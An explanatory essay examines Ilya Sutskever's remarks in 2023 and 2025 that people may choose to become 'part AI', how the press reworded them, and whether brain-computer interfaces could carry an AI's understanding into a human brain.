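# Ilya Sutskever's remark that many people may choose to become "part AI"

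## What Sutskever said in October 2023 and how it was repeated

Ilya Sutskever is an Israeli-Canadian computer scientist who co-founded OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In October 2023, when he was its chief scientist, he told Will Douglas Heaven of *MIT Technology Review* that many people might one day choose to become "part AI". The phrase suggests a person whose mind is joined to an AI, though he did not explain to Heaven how this would work. The remark takes up only a few lines at the end of a long profile, which the magazine published on 26 October. Sutskever had said something similar on the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2023. He returned to the idea on the same podcast in November 2025 and said that he did not like it.

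By then he was one of the best-known researchers in his field. He grew up in Jerusalem and studied in Toronto under Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks (programs that learn from examples and are loosely modelled on the brain). In 2012 he, Hinton and another student, Alex Krizhevsky, built AlexNet, which recognised objects in photographs far better than other software of the time and won over a field that had mostly given up on neural networks. Google then hired him, and OpenAI hired him away in 2015, which Time called the new company's "earliest coup". In 2023 he also sat on OpenAI's board. He gave few interviews. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI’s chief scientist, on his hopes and fears* reposts Heaven's description of him as speaking deliberately, with long pauses while he considers what to say and how to say it. His care in speaking is a reason to take his exact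 words seriously, including the hedges.

The remark depends on a distinction between two kinds of advanced AI. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do the intellectual tasks a person can do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all of them. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, define the terms similarly and complain that writers often use them interchangeably. Sutskever distinguished them in an interview with Sven Strohband released in July 2023, comparing AGI to a co-worker and using superintelligence for something "far more capable than that". A forum user transcribed and annotated the interview in *Ilya Sutskever’s thoughts on AI safety (July 2023)*. Sutskever conceded to Heaven that AGI is less a scientific term than a useful point of reference.

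Sutskever's small-scale example of superintelligence was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In the second game, AlphaGo made a move that commentators took for a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. Sutskever asked Heaven to imagine that kind of insight applied to everything.

By the autumn of 2023, Sutskever's main work had shifted from building the next GPT model to working out how to stop a superintelligence from acting against the people who built it. In July OpenAI had announced a project called superalignment, led by Sutskever and his colleague Jan Leike, to keep superintelligence under control. The company promised the project a fifth of its computing power and set a target of four years. Leike argued that a new project was needed because existing methods assume people can reliably judge what an AI is doing, which gets harder as the AI gets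 cleverer than its judges. Sutskever found a precedent in parents, who act in their baby's interests even though the baby is less intelligent than they are. He wanted future AI to see people the way parents see their children.

### The end of the interview

Heaven thought they had finished talking when Sutskever raised another subject. If people overcame the problem of rogue AI, he asked, would human beings still have a place in a world with smarter machines? Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist* (2023), a Chinese translation of the whole profile, gives the exchange in that order.

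Sutskever answered his own question by saying that "one possibility" was that "many people will choose to become part AI". Adgully's *OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever unlocks AI's future* reprinted the remark in this English wording. Sutskever said the idea might sound crazy by today's standards but expected it to sound less crazy by future ones. "At first, only the most daring, adventurous people will try to do it," he said. Others might follow, "or not". Heaven, taken aback, asked whether he would do it, and whether he would be among the first. Sutskever, already getting up to leave, replied that he did not know, that he had thought about it, and that the true answer was "maybe".

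Sutskever brought up merging, the general name for joining humans and machines, without being asked about it. He was describing a world in which someone has built a superintelligence and it has not turned against people. He presented becoming part AI as something people might do when machines are friendly but smarter than they are, rather than as a defence against hostile machines.

He had laid out the same sequence at more length in July 2023. The first challenge he gave Strohband was alignment, which he likened to designing a nuclear reactor that will not melt down even if someone drives a truck into it. The second was that people with interests of their own might control superintelligences, with unpredictable results. The third was that change and natural selection, which he said applies to ideas and organisations too, would continue even if the first two were solved and everyone enjoyed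 abundance, health and long life. He said "the Neuralink solution of people becoming part AI" might be one way to deal with that, but added, "I don't know." Neuralink is Elon Musk's brain-implant company, so Sutskever had connected the phrase with a particular technology, though he named none to Heaven three months later.

Sutskever may not have said one of the lines attributed to him in the October exchange. In the Wallstreetcn translation, his answer includes a sentence suggesting that becoming part AI may be how humans try to keep up. The English quotations, including Adgully's, lack this sentence. *OpenAI cofounder says humans might become part AI when superintelligent machines rise* (2023), an article in the Indian business magazine Business Today, goes straight from "part AI" to "At first". Most likely, Heaven wrote the sentence as his own explanation between two quotations, and the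 translator ran all three together.

Heaven's sentence about "keeping up" adds a motive for merging with AI, which is that people are already falling behind. Without that sentence, Sutskever says only that people might become part AI, and readers have to infer the reason from the question he had just asked. Heaven's inference is fair, given that question and what Sutskever had said in July about natural selection, but it is safer to treat "keeping up" as Heaven's reading than to quote it as Sutskever's stated reason.

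### What the press changed

Heaven was the first to alter the remark. Near the top of the profile, in a list of Sutskever's more startling opinions, Heaven wrote that he thinks some humans "will one day choose to merge with machines". This strengthens the claim by turning "one possibility" into something Sutskever thinks will happen, but weakens it considerably by turning "many people" into "some humans", since a few volunteers would be enough to make it true. Heaven also replaced "part AI" with "merge with machines", a looser phrase that people use for anything from relying heavily on a chatbot to copying a mind into a computer. A reader who sees the summary first may well read one of those meanings into the quotation.

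Business Today published its version on 31 October. Its quotation starts with a capital letter at "Many people will choose to become part AI", as though the sentence began there. It omits the words "one possibility" and the grammar that made everything after them conditional, so the remark reads as an unqualified prediction.

The magazine's writer did include the hedge. The headline has "might", and two sentences before the quotation the writer reports that Sutskever sees merging as a possibility. But the quotation itself is worded as a certainty, so anyone who copies only the quotation will leave out the caution.

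The magazine reported his answer about himself less accurately. The text under the headline said he "might even be the first one to do this". The bullet-point summary puts him among the first, which is closer, but introduces this with "He added", as if he had volunteered it. In fact, Heaven had to ask, and the reply began with "I don't know". "Might" is an acceptable paraphrase of "maybe", but the article omits that Sutskever was on his way out of the room and declining to commit himself on a question he had not raised. This makes him sound more willing to become "part AI" than his answer did.

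The headline also changes the timing. In it, people become part AI "when superintelligent machines rise", which hints at a robot uprising. In the article, they choose to merge with AI "instead", but it is unclear instead of what. Sutskever described the reverse order, in which people first deal with the danger and only then face the question of their place.

Adgully, a trade news site, kept "One possibility" and so has the best of the English quotations. In its less careful opening sentence, Sutskever envisions a future in which humans "could merge with machines" and machines "might attain human-like intelligence", as if he were equally confident of both. He was much less certain about people becoming part AI than about AGI, which he told Heaven would arrive, whether from OpenAI or from some other company. Heaven likened his confidence about AGI to confidence that there will be another iPhone,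 and the Michael Dukakis Institute, in its summary of the profile, wrote that he "is certain that machines will one day be as smart as humans".

### Whether it was a prediction

*Blurring the Lines to OpenAI’s Vision of a Future*, an article on the cryptocurrency price-tracking site CoinMarketCap, introduces Sutskever's remark with the word "predicted", but then quotes him as saying "One possibility", which is a weaker claim. The article apparently doesn't address the difference.

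Sutskever called people joining their minds to AI a possibility rather than predicting it, so his main sentence can hardly turn out to be wrong, even if nobody ever does it. He gave no date or odds and did not mention other possibilities, so it is unclear whether he thought this one the most probable or merely the most interesting. He also left open how many people would do this. His "or not", two sentences later, expressly allows for the daring to go first and nobody to follow, in which case it is hard to see where the "many people" would come from.

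Parts of Sutskever's answer support reading it as a prediction. He said without hedging that the idea would come to seem less crazy, which is a forecast about attitudes. He also said that the most daring people "will try". On its own, that sentence predicts that at least a few people will attempt it, and it may be the basis for Heaven's "some humans". Heaven was in the room, heard the tone of voice and came away believing that Sutskever expected it to happen. But "At first, only the most daring" can just as naturally continue the imagined case, describing how it will start if it comes about. On that reading, the only forecast in the answer is about what people will find crazy.

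Sutskever's remark that many people may choose to become "part AI" is more fairly described as speculation than as a prediction, though he did make a plain prediction about AGI.

### Who has quoted it since

Business Today, Adgully and CoinMarketCap rewrote Heaven's profile for their own readers and added little beyond changes of wording. Other outlets used different parts of the interview. Fortune (2023) turned to it on 18 November, the day after OpenAI's board, including Sutskever, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Reporters needed to explain who Sutskever was, and Fortune drew on the interview for his work on preventing a rogue superintelligence. The Marketing AI Institute, which teaches marketers about AI, told its readers that the interview was "all about AGI" and defined AGI as AI smarter than humans across many tasks. That definition obscures the distinction Sutskever had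 drawn in July between AGI and superintelligence. When he raised the idea of becoming part AI with Heaven, he was asking about machines that had surpassed human ability, not about AGI, which might resemble a co-worker and take someone's job.

Only CoinMarketCap tied the remark to human obsolescence, the condition in which people are no longer needed for work, discovery or government because AI does these better. It introduced the quotation by mentioning the "potential obsolescence of human intelligence", then compared the idea with Neuralink. Sutskever asked whether there would be room for people in a world of cleverer machines. The two ideas overlap, but people can have a place in a world that does not need their labour, as children and pensioners do now. CoinMarketCap treated the two ideas as the same without arguing that they are.

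More serious writing on obsolescence draws on sources other than Sutskever's remark. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, who name the subject in their title, list Sutskever with Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yuval Noah Harari among influential figures who have "sounded the alarm" about AI. For their theory, they draw on Irving J. Good, who in 1965 described a machine able to design still better machines, and on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work on superintelligence.

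The July interview, in which Sutskever had said which technology he had in mind, drew a little attention of its own on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss the risks of AI. The user who transcribed it wanted less talk of Neuralink and more of gentler technology, such as augmented reality and devices that read the brain from outside the skull. In December 2023, commenters linked to the transcript under a post about whether digital humans and merging with AI are the same thing.

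The clearest sign of how little the October remark has spread is its absence from an essay on the same subject, *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026). The essay, published in The Nation, argues that a wealthy few will merge with AI while everyone else becomes obsolete. It quotes or cites Altman, Musk, Larry Page, Ray Kurzweil and Eliezer Yudkowsky, but never mentions Sutskever. It focuses mainly on Altman, who argued in a 2017 blog post that merging was humanity's best chance of surviving superintelligence. Altman is a much better target for a critic because he recommended merging, which Sutskever did not do in October 2023.

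## What he meant by "part AI"

In November 2025, Sutskever came closer to recommending that people become part AI. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that joining people to AI was the answer to a problem he had raised in July 2023, and he described roughly how it would work. On the same podcast in March 2023, he had given a reason for becoming part AI that he did not mention in his October remark to Heaven.

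### March 2023

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, first interviewed Sutskever at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. He released the recording, *Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI Chief Scientist)* (2023), on 27 March. About twenty minutes in, Patel guessed that Sutskever was working 80-hour weeks to build AGI. He asked what Sutskever would do once it came, and whether he would be satisfied living in "an AI retirement home".

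Sutskever called this a very tricky question and broadened it to where people in general would find meaning. He thought AI could help, because people who talked with an AGI might come to see the world more correctly and become better "on the inside" as a result. He compared this to talking to the best meditation teacher in history. But he also expected the world to change so much that people would find it very hard to understand what was happening or how to contribute. He thought some people would choose to become part AI so they could expand their minds and solve the hardest problems society would face by then. When Patel asked whether he would do it himself, Sutskever said, "It is very tempting."

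In this version, becoming part AI is a choice for ambitious people. Sutskever did not say that anyone would need to do it to keep a job or stay safe from machines, and the AI teacher would be available to people who did not want to become part AI.

Patel then asked whether there would still be physically embodied humans in the year 3000. Sutskever said he had no idea, and objected that the question assumed people get to decide what the world will look like. "Change is the only constant," he said. He hoped for a world with many descendants of human beings, living happy lives and solving their own problems. He would find it very unexciting if a government ran society as an AGI told it to. He preferred a world in which people stay free to make their own mistakes, suffer for them and gradually improve morally, while the AGI acts as a "base safety net".

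### November 2025

The second interview, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, came out on 25 November 2025, after Sutskever had left OpenAI and founded the company Safe Superintelligence. He suggested that AI companies should try to build an AI that cares about all sentient life. Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, so such an AI might not do much for humans. Sutskever granted that it might not be the best aim. He also wished for some cap on the power of the strongest superintelligence, but did not know how to impose one. Patel then asked how a world with many enormous AIs could go well, and how it could stay stable if some were misaligned and some people meant harm.

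Sutskever answered that if the first few very powerful AIs cared about people, he could see things going well "at least for quite some time". The long run was harder, and he said there was an answer that he did not like but that "needs to be considered". He led up to it by describing two arrangements that he thought would fail.

One was a universal high income, which everybody could do well on for a while. But somebody has to keep paying it, and Sutskever pointed out that governments and political structures work for a time and then stop. He repeated his 2023 line about change, this time crediting the Buddhists.

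The other was to give every person an AI that does their bidding. Sutskever said this would be good if it could last indefinitely. The AI would earn money for the person, argue for their needs in politics, and write a short report on what it had done, and the person would say "Great, keep it up." But the person would then be "no longer a participant", which he called a precarious place to be.

He did not explain what makes it precarious. The AI in his example is obedient and good at its job, so he cannot have had rebellion or poverty in mind. The danger most likely follows from what he had just said about politics, that arrangements break down sooner or later. When they do, someone who knows the world only through a short report will struggle to tell whether the AI is still serving them well, and will be out of practice at acting for themselves.

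Sutskever's solution was for people to become part AI "with some kind of Neuralink++". Programmers write "++" to add one to a number, so the name suggests something like Neuralink's implant but better. The AI's understanding would pass to the person "wholesale". The person would then be fully involved in any situation the AI was in, and would no longer need the little report.

He prefaced this by repeating that he did not like it, and finished by saying "I think this is the answer to the equilibrium." His confidence rose as he spoke, from something that needs to be considered, to "a solution", to "the answer", and it is hard to know which of these he would defend if pressed. Patel did not press him, and went on to ask whether human emotions are an example of successful alignment. Sutskever never said what he disliked. It could have been the surgery, the thought of an AI inside one's head,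 or the lack of a better idea.

### Whether he changed his mind

| | March 2023 | October 2023 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | What will you do after AGI comes? | Will people have a place among smarter machines? (his own question) | How could a world of powerful AIs stay stable? |
| Who would join | "Some people" | "Many people", perhaps, with the most daring first | "People", with no number given |
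| Why | To expand their minds and solve society's hardest problems | No stated reason | To understand and take part in what their AIs do |
| By what means | None named | None named | "Some kind of Neuralink++" |
| His attitude | "Very tempting" for himself | "Maybe" for himself | Dislikes it as a solution but calls it the answer |

Sutskever's remarks in 2023 and 2025 were about different things, so they don't necessarily show that he went from temptation to distaste. In 2023, Patel and Heaven each asked whether he would become part AI himself. Nobody asked him that in 2025, when he said he disliked joining with AI as a way of keeping society stable. A person could be tempted to expand their own mind and still dislike a world in which everyone has to do so to matter. His two answers about himself are easier to compare. "Maybe" is a little less enthusiastic than "very tempting", but this is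 weak evidence of a change, since he had never said yes.

His reason changed less between 2023 and 2025 than the table suggests. In March 2023 he already worried that people would not understand what was going on or know how to contribute, and the person he described in 2025 as "no longer a participant" has the same problem. The government that runs society on an AGI's instructions is in much the same position as the man who tells his AI to keep it up. In both years, Sutskever's remedy was for people to understand more by joining with an AI.

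The number of people who would need the remedy did change. In March 2023 it was for those who wanted to work on the hardest problems, and he hoped that people generally would go on running their own lives with an AGI in the background. In 2025 he proposed it right after rejecting a plan to give every person an AI. He presumably meant it for everyone, or nearly everyone, since those who didn't join would still be reading little reports from their AIs.

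Sutskever had also raised the brain link before 2025. He mentioned Neuralink to Strohband in July 2023, while discussing a world that keeps changing even after AI has brought abundance. That is close to the problem he was discussing with Patel in 2025, so comparing these two statements is the fairest way to tell whether his view changed. He offered the link only as a possibility in 2023, but in November 2025 he thought it was the answer and disliked it. He seems to have become surer that long-run stability would require people to join with AI, and less happy about it.

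The October remark came between these two statements and addresses a similar question about people's place once the danger of rogue AI has passed, so it is reasonable to suppose that Sutskever had a brain link in mind when he spoke to Heaven. But anyone who quotes the remark as a comment on brain implants is taking that detail from other interviews.

### What counts as part AI

The 2025 passage suggests a working definition. A person is part AI if they come to understand whatever the AI understands without the AI having to explain it. Sutskever never put it in those words, and the definition fits some cases much better than others.

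By Sutskever's account, relying on AI does not make someone part AI, even if they use a chatbot all day for work, advice and company. The owner of the personal AI in his 2025 example relies on AI far more, for income and even for a voice in politics, and Sutskever presents becoming part AI as the remedy for that person's situation. In a March 2023 interview, he also distinguished becoming part AI from learning from an AI teacher, though he thought the teacher could change people inwardly. Earlier in that interview, he described asking a descendant of ChatGPT for research ideas and did not suggest that this would make anyone part AI.

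Altman uses "merge" much more broadly. Torres reports that Altman has suggested it might start with people becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". If that counts, the merge is well under way. Sutskever's version has not started, and evidence that people are growing attached to chatbots does little to show whether he was right.

Brain implants are a step toward the technology Sutskever's proposal would need. Ashlee Vance's *The Merge*, a cover story for LIFE magazine, centers on Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, who can move a cursor on a screen by thinking. The implant is a brain-computer interface, a device that connects the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or sending signals into it. Arbaugh moves the cursor by sending information out of his brain, but Sutskever's proposal depends on information coming in, and it would have to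 be far richer than a cursor position. If Arbaugh uses his cursor to open a chatbot, he still has to read the answer on the screen.

Arbaugh may already be part AI in a literal sense, because the software that turns his brain signals into movements was trained on data. But it only infers where he wants the cursor to go, which he already knows, so it gives him no new understanding of the world. The "++" stands for everything that separates Arbaugh's implant from what Sutskever described, and Sutskever did not say how anyone would achieve it.

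In 2025 he plainly meant a person who receives an AI's understanding directly, but it is unclear what else would come with that understanding. To understand a tax treaty as an AI does, a person might need only the facts and the reasoning. They might also need the AI's sense of what matters, and then the link would change the person's values as well as what the person knows. He also did not say whether the link would work in the other direction, so that the AI would learn what the person wants.

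He was also vague about whether the result would be one mind or two. "Part AI" sounds like a single person who is partly machine. Yet when Sutskever explained the link, he said that "the AI understands something, and we understand it too", which sounds like two minds sharing what they know. If there are two minds, one of them has to make the final decision when they disagree, and he did not say which. Being "fully" involved in a situation could mean deciding what to do or just understanding everything the AI decides, and only the first would clearly make the person a participant again.

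The remaining case is mind uploading, a hypothetical process that would copy a person's mind into a computer and leave the biological body behind. In 2016, Altman called this the "full-on-crazy version" of the merge and said he would love it. According to Torres, Altman has signed up with Nectome, a company that is meant to upload his brain when he dies. Sutskever's 2025 proposal differs from uploading because an implant needs a living brain to connect to, and a person who is only part AI presumably keeps some part that is not AI.

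His March 2023 remarks are less clear about uploading. When Patel asked him about embodied humans in the year 3000, he did not say that he expected people to keep their bodies. The "descendants of human beings" he hoped for might be biological or digital. Uploading could also serve the purpose he had in 2025, since uploaded minds, as Torres describes them, could share memories and experiences almost instantly. Uploading is best treated as a possibility he neither proposed nor ruled out.

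### Responses to the 2025 passage

Few people discussed the passage. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), a commentary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum the day the interview came out, concentrates on what Sutskever said about scaling, the practice of improving AI by building bigger models with more data and computing power. It also accuses him of fanciful theorising about the brain, for example in treating an artificial neuron as equivalent to a biological one, but it doesn't mention his proposal to connect brains to AIs.

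Sutskever's only known clarification was also about scaling. Three days after the interview, The Decoder (2025), an AI news site, reported that he had written on X that current methods would keep producing improvements, but that something important would still be missing. He did not qualify his remarks about Neuralink++, but hardly anybody was discussing them, so his silence does not show that he stood by every word.

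The fullest response came from Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long commentaries on AI news. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever*, posted in December 2025, he gave Sutskever "big points" for admitting that nobody knows of a great solution, and for seeing that people will stop doing things once AIs do them better. He then dismissed the proposal in one sentence, writing that the brain link "does not meaningfully solve any of the problems here". In his summary, he wrote that Sutskever disliked the idea but thought it was at least a solution, and he left out the stronger line that followed, in which Sutskever called it the answer.

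Mowshowitz did not argue for his verdict on the link, but his preceding comments suggest a reason. He expects people to hand over more and more actions and decisions to AIs, because those who refuse will fall behind those who don't. AIs would then gain control, power and wealth even if every step were voluntary and nothing went wrong. On this view, people drop out because of competition. Sutskever seems to think they drop out because they don't understand enough, since his proposed cure works by sharing understanding. But someone who understands every decision an AI makes may still do better by letting it decide. This objection is strongest if being "fully" involved means only understanding what the AI does. If Sutskever meant that the joined person would decide, he would have to explain why such people would not lose out to others who let their AIs act without them.

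Sutskever does not appear to have returned to the subject publicly in 2026. News coverage has focused more on his company, Safe Superintelligence. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that the company had raised $7 billion and might soon show its first product.

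## Whether joining with AI would keep people from being left behind

Sutskever never set out a formal case for joining with AI. Pieced together from his interviews, it rests on four premises:

1. AI will outdo people who have no link to it.
2. People who only receive reports from their AIs lose their part in events.
3. Engineers can build a link that carries understanding between a brain and a machine.
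4. A person with such a link would contribute something, or at least keep control.

All four have to hold, and he argued only for the one about reports.

### Older versions

Altman made a similar case six years before Sutskever spoke to Heaven. In his 2017 post "The Merge", he reasoned that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so people and machines should become "one team". Otherwise, he thought, people might become the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a bigger one. He believed the merge had already begun, because phones directed what people did and social media feeds determined how they felt.

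Altman wants people to merge with AI to avoid conflict, so his merge need not give them any knowledge. He could therefore count close friendship with a chatbot as a form of merging. That makes his version much easier to achieve than Sutskever's, but also less convincing. A person can be devoted to a chatbot whose maker wants something quite different from what the person wants, and it is hard to see how the friendship would prevent a conflict.

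Musk's version is about speed. He has described the long-term purpose of Neuralink as a high-bandwidth connection that would let people live in symbiosis with AI. "You just can't communicate through your fingers," he said. "It's just too slow." The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) quote this in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* to dispute it. Musk worries that people send information too slowly, whereas Sutskever worries that they don't understand what their AIs are doing. Sending information faster would do little for the man in Sutskever's example, who has nothing to tell his AI except "keep it up".

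Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay on where AI is heading, is closer to Sutskever's view. It argues that people will struggle to keep their "collective grasp on the world" without some fusion of human and machine.

### Whether AI will outdo unaided people

In his November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever guessed that a system that could learn as well as a person, and then surpass people, was 5 to 20 years away. Zheng and Meister also expect machines to excel at every task people now do. They point out that organisers of tournaments for the video game StarCraft limit machines to a human rate of actions to keep matches fair.

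Few people who work on AI would dispute this premise, except over dates. But people can be outdone without being left behind. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, and professional players still have careers because audiences want to watch people. The argument depends on AI taking over the work that gives people a say in what happens, such as running companies, making discoveries and governing. In that work, there is no comparable reason to prefer a human if the results are worse.

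### Whether a report is enough

Suppose someone's AI writes a million words of emails, contracts and notes to other AIs every day. At 250 words a minute, the owner could read 12% of that in eight hours. A one-page report of 500 words would contain one word for every 2,000 the AI wrote, and the AI would choose what to include.

The owner therefore has to rely on summaries, but so do government ministers and company directors, and they still play a part in events. They can call for the files, question whoever wrote the summary, listen to rivals and dismiss people. The owner of an AI could do much the same, for instance by using a second AI to audit the first.

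The comparison fails if the AI is much smarter than its owner. A minister can usually follow an official's reasoning within a few hours. The owner of a superintelligence might not be able to follow its reasoning at all, and the second AI's audit would only give them another report. So the premise is right about the person Sutskever described, who reads and approves. Whether it holds for a more demanding owner depends on how much of the AI's work anyone can explain to a human.

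### What brain implants do in 2026

About 100 people had received research implants for movement or communication by March 2026, according to BCI Intel, a website that tracks these implants. Neuralink had 21 participants then and more than 30 by November, when US regulators let it begin its first pivotal trial, the stage whose results can support a request to sell a device. Silverman cautions in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant is still investigational.

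The fastest implants decode attempted speech. As the user tries to speak, electrodes record activity in the part of the brain that controls the speech muscles, and software works out the most likely sounds and then the most likely words. The best-tested system comes from the University of California, Davis. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes how a man with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body, used it at home for more than 3,800 hours and kept a full-time job. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026) names him as Casey Harrell.

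On 28 October, Neuralink announced a higher speed of 75 words a minute, which one participant reached in the first week of use. *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, notes that the company has not published a full paper or said what task the participant was doing. In *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名*, 江流川 (2026) compares the result with earlier academic ones and concludes that Neuralink does not lead on every measure. A team at the University of California, San Francisco had reached 78 words a minute in 2023. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) reports that typing with attempted finger movements is slower but very accurate.

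| Implant | What the user attempts | Words a minute | Errors | Who used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2023 (江流川) | Speech | 62 | 23.8% of words | One person |
| Neuralink, 2026 (凤凰网) | Speech | 75 | 5.8% of words | One person, first week |
| UC Davis, 2026 (Card and colleagues) | Speech | 56 on average in daily life | Under 1% of words in tests | One person, 19 months at home |
| Brown, 2026 (Brown University) | Finger movements | 22 at best | 1.6% of words | The faster of two people |

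These systems do somewhat better in tests than in ordinary use. When Harrell repeated sentences from a screen, the software got more than 99% of the words right. When he chose his own words, 53% of his sentences came out exactly as he meant them at the first attempt, though he marked strictly and often ran several sentences together. Neuralink's error rate may also differ once its participants use the implant for ordinary conversation.

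Communicating at 56 words a minute is a great help to someone who cannot speak, but it is only about a third of the 160 words a minute that Zheng and Meister give as a comfortable speed for a spoken presentation. Neuralink's target is 140, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). An implant that met this target would let a paralysed person talk about as fast as a healthy one. That would be a major medical advance, but it would not make anyone the equal of a superintelligence.

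Sutskever's proposal depends mostly on sending signals into the brain, an area with much less progress. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page lists its trial of artificial vision as "upcoming", with a first implant in a blind cat. Patients with older retinal implants, which stimulate the eye to restore sight, all remained legally blind, according to Zheng and Meister. BCI Intel counts 47 people with a newer retinal implant called PRIMA and more than 200,000 with deep brain stimulators, which treat Parkinson's disease and similar conditions. People can live with a stimulator that sends current into the brain, but the current only eases symptoms and does not convey information.

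Some companies hope to replace electrodes altogether. On 17 November 2026 Neuralink received a US patent on an interface made of living neurons. According to Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026), surgeons would lay lab-grown neurons on the surface of the brain. The neurons would grow into the brain, and a device would record their activity with a camera or electrodes and stimulate them with light. Two of the inventors founded a rival company in 2021, so the idea is probably at least five years old.

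Altman has backed the same general aim by co-founding Merge Labs. When the company launched in January 2026 with about $250 million, some of it from OpenAI, it said it would connect to neurons with molecules and ultrasound rather than implants in brain tissue. A patent and a research plan are evidence that serious people want a two-way link, but neither shows whether it would convey understanding.

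### How much a brain can take in

Even a perfect connection to AI might not help if the brain itself is slow. Zheng and Meister estimate that human thought and action run at about 10 bits a second, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice. Their simplest example is a skilled typist who types 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second.

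The typist's fingers might be what limits the rate, so the paper also covers tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. One record holder memorised the cube in about 5.5 seconds. Specifying one arrangement out of all the possible ones takes 65 bits, so he took in just under 12 bits a second, and finger speed did not limit that rate. The paper's figures for other tasks range from 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to 45 for reading and 50 for recognising objects, so 10 is only a rough figure.

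"The Unbearable Slowness of Being" predicts that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second no matter how many electrodes he had, and suggests that he use a telephone instead. Implant hardware is already faster than that. The company Paradromics reports a benchmark of more than 200 bits a second for its own device, about twenty times the paper's estimate for an entire person.

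At five characters a word and one bit a character, the AI that writes a million words a day produces about 5 million bits daily. A person who absorbed 10 bits a second would need 139 hours to take in one day's output, and a person who absorbed 45 bits a second would need 31. If Zheng and Meister are right about where the limit lies, a link that goes through a person's conscious attention can't keep up with the AI any better than reading can, and could deliver only a selection of the output, which would be another little report.

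Critics have mostly accepted the numbers but questioned their scope. Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025) reports that Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist there, called the findings "airtight" for conscious tasks but thought the rate could be much higher if it included unconscious ones such as walking. This objection matters less to Sutskever's idea than it might seem, because a person who absorbs a situation unconsciously would hardly be participating in it.

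Jiang (2026) points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* that all the measurements come from people who act through an ordinary body, so they leave open whether plans or meanings flow faster inside the head. This point is more useful to Sutskever. Jiang considers it an empirical question, but doubts that the gain would be large, because brains evolved to control bodies that move at a certain speed.

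The brain also has plenty of storage space. Zheng and Meister calculate that a hundred years of learning without sleep would add up to less than 4 gigabytes, while the connections between neurons could store up to 50 terabytes. A device that changed those connections directly might bypass the slow route through attention. But the brain has about 100 trillion connections, and nobody knows which ones to change to make someone understand a particular thing, such as a tax treaty.

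Jiang gives a reason to think that it would be hard. Copying a pianist's brain activity into a beginner would not make the beginner a pianist, because the pattern fits one person's hands, muscles and years of correcting mistakes. Jiang limits this argument to physical skills and sets aside whether a device could write facts and ideas into a brain, which Sutskever's idea requires. Transferring understanding would probably be hard for some of the same reasons, since people grasp a new idea by connecting it to what they already know, and that differs from person to person. If so, an AI would have to learn each brain separately and translate ideas into a form it could use.

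No known law of nature rules out such a link, but no implant in use today sends even the meaning of a sentence into the brain. For now, the premise is a hope about a technology in its very early stages.

### What the person would add

Suppose that someone did build the link. The joined pair would still need a reason to keep its human half.

People who think that humans and machines do better together used to cite chess. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any mixture of people and machines, beating grandmasters who also had computers. They won because they were good at directing the programs and choosing between them. Chess programs have since become so strong that human advice rarely improves their moves. In top-level correspondence chess, where players are allowed to use programs, nearly all games now end in draws.

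Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 and found a similar pattern in other kinds of work. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Adding the AI helped when the person was the stronger partner, but adding the person made the results worse when the AI was stronger. Teams did better at creating things, such as text, than at making decisions.

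A trial that Ethan Goh and colleagues published the same year shows how this can happen. They gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose and let half the doctors use GPT-4, then one of the best language models. The doctors who had GPT-4 often failed to use its good advice. They scored barely higher than the doctors without it, while GPT-4 on its own beat the doctors without it by 16 percentage points.

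The AIs in these studies are now old, and with better ones the person is more likely to be the weaker partner. But Sutskever could fairly answer that none of the people studied had the link to an AI that he describes. The doctors did badly because they could not tell when the AI was right, and someone who shared its understanding could. That person would no longer make the team worse, but would still have nothing to add, because someone who understands exactly what the AI understands will reach the same diagnosis more slowly.

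People who wait to join with AI may find it is too late if competitors have left them out, as Mowshowitz's comments on competition suggest they would. Zheng and Meister expect people to be left out on the roads too. They write that once the last human driver retires, engineers can rebuild the roads for machines that think hundreds of times faster, and that people should then keep off them, as snails should keep off highways.

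### Taking part without being useful

Sutskever wanted people who join with AI to be participants, and he did not say in 2025 that they would be more productive. People often value taking part in things that a machine would do better.

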